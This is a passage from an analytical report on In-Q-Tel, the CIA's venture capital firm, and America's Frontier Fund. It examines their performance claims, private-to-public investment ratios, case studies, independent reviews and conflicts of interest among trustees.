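The search for sponsors could be the most valuable part, because IQT's role has usually ended after the pilot. The scouting will probably be more useful in AI than in hypersonic missiles, because more than 80 percent of the companies IQT backs sell to commercial customers as well as to government, and AI has far more such companies.

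Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary in charge of the office, defined success over the next 12 months as getting "validated commercial prototypes out of the lab" and into field evaluations with combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations around the world. Dodd gave no number, so a handful would be enough. A field evaluation is also only a pilot, and Michael had told the House in May that his office's task was not "to admire small-scale pilot programs". West's measure would not count a prototype that troops test but never receive.

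The agreement also seems to add another of the front doors that Hegseth complained about. His January memo made DIU the Pentagon's main point of contact for commercial technology companies. Nine months later, an office under the same technology chief asked IQT to find such companies. Dodd must have known about the overlap, since he had been DIU's acting deputy director in January. He may have intended the arrangement that Bowsher and Beck described, in which IQT finds companies early and DIU takes them on later. But the stated aim is to field "mature commercial solutions", which is DIU's job.

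### America's Frontier Fund

AFF grew out of the same circle as Darby's testimony. Louie and Darby both sat on the NSCAI, the artificial intelligence commission led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. CyberScoop's *White House backed fund promises to accelerate ‘deep tech’ advancements in cybersecurity* traces AFF to the commission's work. James Lewis, a technology analyst at a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that the commission's 756-page report had made the White House keen to encourage such organizations. Alvarez, Ling and Stebbins (2025) later proposed extending IQT's model beyond intelligence through a non-governmental accelerator for small and mid-sized companies whose technology meets critical national needs.

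AFF launched in 2022 with gifts from Schmidt, Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel, and Craigslist founder Craig Newmark. They gave to the non-profit, not to the for-profit fund inside it. AFF's founders hoped this structure would let it invest like a business while the non-profit kept it to its mission. Jordan Blashek, AFF's president, said, much as Darby had, that few funds concentrated on deep tech. AFF planned to start by studying fields such as new materials, quantum computing, and chip design and packaging.

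AFF was also to lead the Quad Investor Network, which the White House announced in May 2022. The network was meant to help investors in the Quad democracies (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) invest in new technology together. IQT already had a similar arrangement for intelligence work, a fund for foreign companies that the American, British and Australian governments pay for.

Steve Blank, a former Silicon Valley entrepreneur who has known Louie for decades, made the fullest case for AFF in *National Industrial Policy*, written a month after the CHIPS and Science Act passed. He argued that the United States had left its industrial policy to venture capitalists, who want businesses that can be profitable within ten years, so technologies that take longer, such as fusion power, fail for lack of money. China, he wrote, had more than $700 billion in state-guided investment funds.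 AFF planned to raise $1 billion from public and private sources and to wait longer for profits than venture capitalists do.

Blank thought that programs such as DIU and IQT had largely failed to bring new technologies to scale, and he gave four reasons. Government agencies have little access to top investors and lack the skills to help founders turn ideas into businesses. The Pentagon encourages start-ups but does not spend enough on their products, and nobody, public or private, supplies patient capital.

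The first two reasons do not apply well to IQT, because Louie himself ran it and Bowsher was a venture capitalist before he joined. The complaint about Pentagon spending is much stronger, and Beck later said much the same. But AFF cannot do anything about it, because an investment fund does not buy drones or sensors for the military.

That leaves patient capital, where AFF could make a real difference. Blank attributed AFF's patience to its non-profit status, but AFF's investment arm is for-profit. If it takes money from ordinary investors, they will expect it back in about ten years, as venture funds usually promise. AFF can wait longer only if its investors agree or if government provides some of the money on easier terms.

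Even the full billion would be small compared with the more than $200 billion that the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which also answers to Michael, now has authority to lend. Michael told the House that the office had made more than $2 billion in loans and conditional commitments in a year, for work such as separating rare earths and making magnets. Loans suit a magnet factory with customers, but they would do little for two physicists with a refrigerator-sized sensor and no income to repay a loan.

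## What the performance figures and outside scrutiny show

Darby opened his February 2020 testimony by saying that IQT had about 500 portfolio companies and that 78 percent of them had successfully piloted their technology, according to the House Intelligence Committee transcript. He said intelligence agencies had then adopted 57 percent "of those companies".

### Pilots and adoptions

Seventy-eight percent of 500 is 390 companies. If "those companies" means the 390 with successful pilots, agencies had adopted products from about 222 companies, or 44 percent of the portfolio. If it means all 500, the number is 285. The first reading is more natural, and its lower number is safer to use.

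Darby did not define "adoption". Either number would be impressive if the word meant that agencies paid for a product and relied on it, but a cheap license for a small team of analysts might count the same as an agency-wide contract worth $100 million. IQT has counted generously before. In *Maximizing the Returns of Government Venture Capital Programs*, a 2011 study for the National Defense University, Mara noted that IQT reported more than 100 "technology transition events", which included prototypes and field trials of products that agencies might never buy.

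Mara also found that only about 25 percent of the companies backed by IQT or OnPoint, a similar Army fund, won government contracts after the investment. This is well below Darby's 44 percent adoption rate, but both figures could be right. They are nine years apart, Mara may have missed secret contracts, and agencies can use a product that IQT's development money has already paid for. Still, it would be unwise to treat the adoption rate as a sales rate.

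Darby gave no dates either. Some of the 500 companies had been in the portfolio for many years and others had probably just joined, so the eventual adoption rate could be higher than 44 percent. But agencies may have stopped using some of the products they adopted. The biggest gap is that the figures don't show what agencies would have bought without IQT. If the CIA would have found a popular database program by itself a year later, IQT saved it a year, which may be valuable but is worth much less than the program itself.

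The best available evidence on whether IQT brings in new suppliers is a survey that Mara sent to about 100 companies in June 2009. Of the 39 IQT companies that replied, 26 percent thought they had been highly or extremely likely to sell to the government before dealing with IQT, compared with 79 percent afterwards. Mara also found from contract records that at least 62 of IQT's 103 companies had received no government contract or small-business research grant before IQT invested. This is decent evidence that IQT does bring in new suppliers. But the companies were recalling their old expectations after taking IQT's money, and satisfied companies were probably more likely to reply. The respondents also seem to have been too optimistic, given how few companies won contracts.

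Bowsher told German in 2025 that "pilots and adoptions" were still IQT's goal, but German's article has no newer counts of either. Fortune estimates from 25 years of tax filings that IQT has invested a total of at least $1.8 billion.

### Private money per public dollar

IQT also often cites how much private money accompanies each dollar it invests. The ratio was $2.15 to $1 in March 2001, according to *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001), the full report of the Business Executives for National Security (BENS) panel. David Petraeus, then CIA director, put it at $9 to $1 in 2012. By 2025 IQT's figure was around $40 to $1.

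The ratio of private to public money depends partly on which public dollars are counted. IQT reported that it had attracted more than $1.4 billion of private money through 2007. By then it had received about $350 million in government funding and put about $150 million of that directly into companies. The private money was about nine times the amount IQT had invested, but only about four times the government funding, which is what taxpayers had paid.

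A bigger problem is that the ratio does not show who persuaded whom. Suppose IQT buys a $500,000 stake in a start-up while private firms put in $20 million. The ratio is 40 to 1 even if the private firms had decided to invest before IQT got involved. Venture investments have also grown much larger since 2001, which probably explains a lot of the increase. IQT's move to fewer, larger investments, which Axios reported in May 2026, could lower the ratio again without making IQT any less useful.

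Mara thought the private money would almost certainly have come without IQT or funds like it. In the survey, 59 percent of IQT companies said they would very likely have raised enough money anyway. Only about a third of the companies in which IQT had bought a stake considered the stake highly or extremely important for developing their technology. Nearly two-thirds said this of the paid development work.

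IQT probably has some influence on investors. Paul Kwan of General Catalyst told German that IQT's technical review was worth enduring for the stamp of approval. But if private investors put in $40 for every dollar from IQT, they are not neglecting the companies IQT chooses, which weakens Darby's argument that they neglect technologies the country needs.

### Keyhole, Palantir and two smaller companies

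IQT's best-known success is Keyhole, which made three-dimensional mapping software. When IQT invested in 2003, Keyhole was marketing the software to home buyers who wanted to look around a neighborhood, according to Nextgov's *Risky business* (2006). Within months the Pentagon and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency were using it in the Iraq war. Google bought Keyhole in October 2004 and turned its product into Google Earth. IQT invested its gains from the sale in other technologies.

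Keyhole is good evidence that IQT can get a commercial product to military users quickly. But Google Earth might exist even without IQT, since Google might have bought Keyhole anyway or built its own maps. Keyhole also made software, which Darby said investors liked, so its success is little help in deciding whether government should fund chips or quantum computers.

Palantir was worth $250 billion when German wrote about it in July 2025, although its yearly revenue was under $3 billion. That value reflects the earnings shareholders expect and doesn't measure what the CIA has gained from Palantir's software. Palantir might also have found the money without IQT, because its co-founder Peter Thiel was already rich from PayPal. IQT's introductions to intelligence analysts probably helped the company more than IQT's investment did.

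IQT has backed more than 800 companies, and any investor with that many is likely to have a few big successes. A somewhat better test of how well it chooses is the NatSec 100, an annual index of the fastest-growing venture-backed defense start-ups. IQT had invested in 32 of the companies in the 2025 index, far more than any other fund. This suggests that IQT chooses well, but the count may also reflect the unusually large number of investments it makes in this field.

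Two much smaller companies are better evidence that IQT makes a difference. One makes the Molar Mic, a communicator that clips onto a back tooth and sends sound through the wearer's bones. Its chief executive, Peter Hadrovic, told German that the device would not exist without IQT's 2009 investment. The other, Bounce Imaging, makes a camera-covered ball that soldiers throw into a room before entering it. The company did about $1 million of business a year, mostly with police forces, before IQT invested in 2018, and expected $15 million in 2025.

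Neither company could promise venture capitalists a billion-dollar market, so it is easier to believe that IQT's help was decisive. Their founders could still be wrong about what would have happened without it, and founders whose companies failed might give a different account. These companies also fill a slightly different gap from the one Darby described to Congress, since chips have a huge market.

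### What outside reviewers found

In the intelligence authorization for fiscal year 2000, Congress asked for an "independent cost versus benefit assessment" of IQT. The CIA gave the job to BENS, which assembled a panel of 30 business executives. The panel spent six months on the review, with help from the RAND Corporation and the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Its members and staff interviewed more than 100 people, including CIA managers and technology users, congressional staff and companies that had worked with IQT.

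Several panel members were skeptical at first, and some ran investment firms that IQT might compete with. They concluded that the potential advantage to the CIA outweighed the risk, but they had little to judge because IQT had completed only three pilots, including an electronic briefing tool that the CIA used for the president-elect during the 2000–01 transition.

The panel was more critical of how IQT and the CIA measured success. The two organizations had tried two sets of measures in two years, and neither set had kept up with changes in IQT. Congress, the CIA and IQT each had a different idea of what success meant. A new product also had to pass as many as six review boards before the CIA could add it to its computer systems, so IQT's results depended heavily on a process it did not control. The panel wanted to judge IQT by how fast it got technology into use at the CIA and by its progress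 toward supporting itself financially.

This was the fourth review of IQT in about two years, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001). The panel asked for no more reviews, apart from required audits, until a full assessment in July 2004. Reinert's *In-Q-Tel* reports that the CIA renewed IQT's charter without that assessment, and that nobody had done a comparable independent study by 2013.

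Reinert wrote a legal argument based on published sources, including Mara's survey, and concluded that IQT's risks outweighed its benefits. He wanted IQT to stop buying shares and fund only licenses and development work. He worried mainly that owning shares could draw the CIA into foreign disputes. In 2006, for example, IQT invested in a company whose software Canadian hospitals used to track patients' records. Ontario's government investigated and found no sign that the CIA was looking at the records.

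That is weak evidence of harm, and IQT would have lost its board observers and investment gains by giving up shares. Reinert's case for another independent review is much stronger.

A good review would compare companies that IQT backed with similar ones that it nearly backed. The economist Sabrina Howell and her co-authors did something like this for Air Force research awards to small firms, comparing applicants whose scores fell just above and just below the cut-off. Such firms should be much alike, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from the award. Winning an open competition, in which firms proposed their own ideas, made a firm more likely to raise venture capital and win other defense contracts later. Winning a conventional competition, in which the Air Force specified the technology it wanted, had no clear effect on either.

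These results do not apply directly to IQT. The Air Force received no shares or seat at board meetings in return for its awards, and IQT negotiates its deals one at a time instead of ranking applicants by score. If anything, the results are a mild warning, because IQT starts from a list of problems that agencies want solved, as the conventional competitions did. IQT turns down most of the companies it meets, so it probably has the records of near misses that a similar study would need. Agencies would also have to show researchers which products they had bought, some of which are secret.

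### Trustees with ties to IQT's companies

The Wall Street Journal reviewed investment records and interviewed current and former IQT officials for *The CIA's Venture-Capital Firm, Like Its Sponsor, Operates in the Shadows* (2016). It found that nearly half of IQT's trustees had a financial connection to a company IQT had funded. IQT had backed businesses with such a connection at least 17 times, and in three cases a trustee sat on the company's board.

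Business Insider's *Some of the people investing the CIA's money in startups* adds that IQT had 11 trustees, so "nearly half" probably means five. It also says that a trustee had a financial stake in each of the 17 cases, whereas the Journal reported only "a financial link of some sort", which need not mean owning shares. One of the trustees Business Insider names, Howard Cox of the venture firm Greylock, had served on the 2001 panel. IQT's reviewers and trustees clearly came from overlapping circles, though this does not show that the panel was biased.

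The Journal's most detailed case is Forterra, a virtual-reality company whose products had little commercial appeal. Charles Boyd, a retired Air Force general, joined the boards of both Forterra and IQT in 2006. He recommended that IQT invest, and it did the next year. Boyd said he took no part in the decision and received nothing for the recommendation. Forterra won some government contracts but closed in 2010, and IQT and other investors lost heavily. Boyd's stock options paid nothing, and he said the company gave him only $5,000 as it closed.

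The Journal documented a tie and a recommendation, but Boyd hardly profited from either. A trustee could gain more in other cases. The Journal reported that companies typically received $15 of outside money for each dollar from IQT, and argued that this made them more likely to succeed and their stock options more valuable. The argument is reasonable, but it describes only a possible benefit, and the newspaper did not show that any trustee had steered money for personal gain.

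IQT lets trustees recommend companies they have ties to, provided they disclose the ties to IQT and the CIA and stay out of the review and the vote. IQT told the Journal that it needed people with industry connections to find good technology. A CIA spokesman said the safeguards had worked well. Jeffrey Smith, who helped design IQT as the CIA's general counsel and later became its outside lawyer, called the arrangement "to some extent a balance".

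These rules are sensible, but staff may still find it hard to treat a trustee's recommendation like any other. Staff also had a financial interest in IQT's investments. Reinert describes a mandatory fund, reported in 2005, that took 20 to 40 percent of employees' salaries and invested one dollar for every three that IQT invested. Employees therefore shared in losses, as private investors do, but they also had a reason to care about profits at an organization that is supposed to put agencies' needs first.

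### Eric Schmidt and America's Frontier Fund

Similar questions arose about AFF before it had made any investments. The Tech Transparency Project, which investigates technology companies, published *Eric Schmidt's Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending* on May 25, 2022, the day Louie testified to the Senate. Besides Louie's service on Schmidt's commission, the group documented that AFF's president, Blashek, came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic and investment organization, whose chief executive sat on AFF's board. AFF briefly posted a draft press release that included Schmidt in a list of directors and "anchor funders", but its website did not list him as a director.

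Schmidt also had investments in AI, chips and advanced networks, the fields AFF planned to start with. The group inferred from this that he could use AFF to direct public money to his own companies. It did not identify a case of him doing so, and AFF was just launching.

*Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, a July 2023 follow-up from the Tech Transparency Project, reported that AFF had told regulators it expected $100 million in federal contracts by the end of that year. New Mexico's State Investment Council had also approved a $100 million investment of state money in AFF's fund. AFF said that it had neither applied for nor received CHIPS Act money and that it had not lobbied for the act, though it paid a law firm at least $140,000 in lobbying fees in 2022. Its statement about lobbying could still be true if the firm was working on something else.

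Louie testified in a personal capacity, but parts of his Senate testimony closely resembled comments that AFF's chief scientist had sent to the Commerce Department two months earlier. Louie and the chief scientist both complained that technology investment was concentrated in five coastal cities. Senators therefore had good reason to treat his testimony as AFF's case as well as his own, although the resemblance does not make his figures on chips wrong.

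Schmidt's spokesperson said he had volunteered his time on government committees and complied with all disclosure requirements, a reply that concerned his public service more than AFF. IQT requires trustees to disclose their ties and stay out of the vote, but in 2022 the Tech Transparency Project could not establish whether AFF would have comparable rules.
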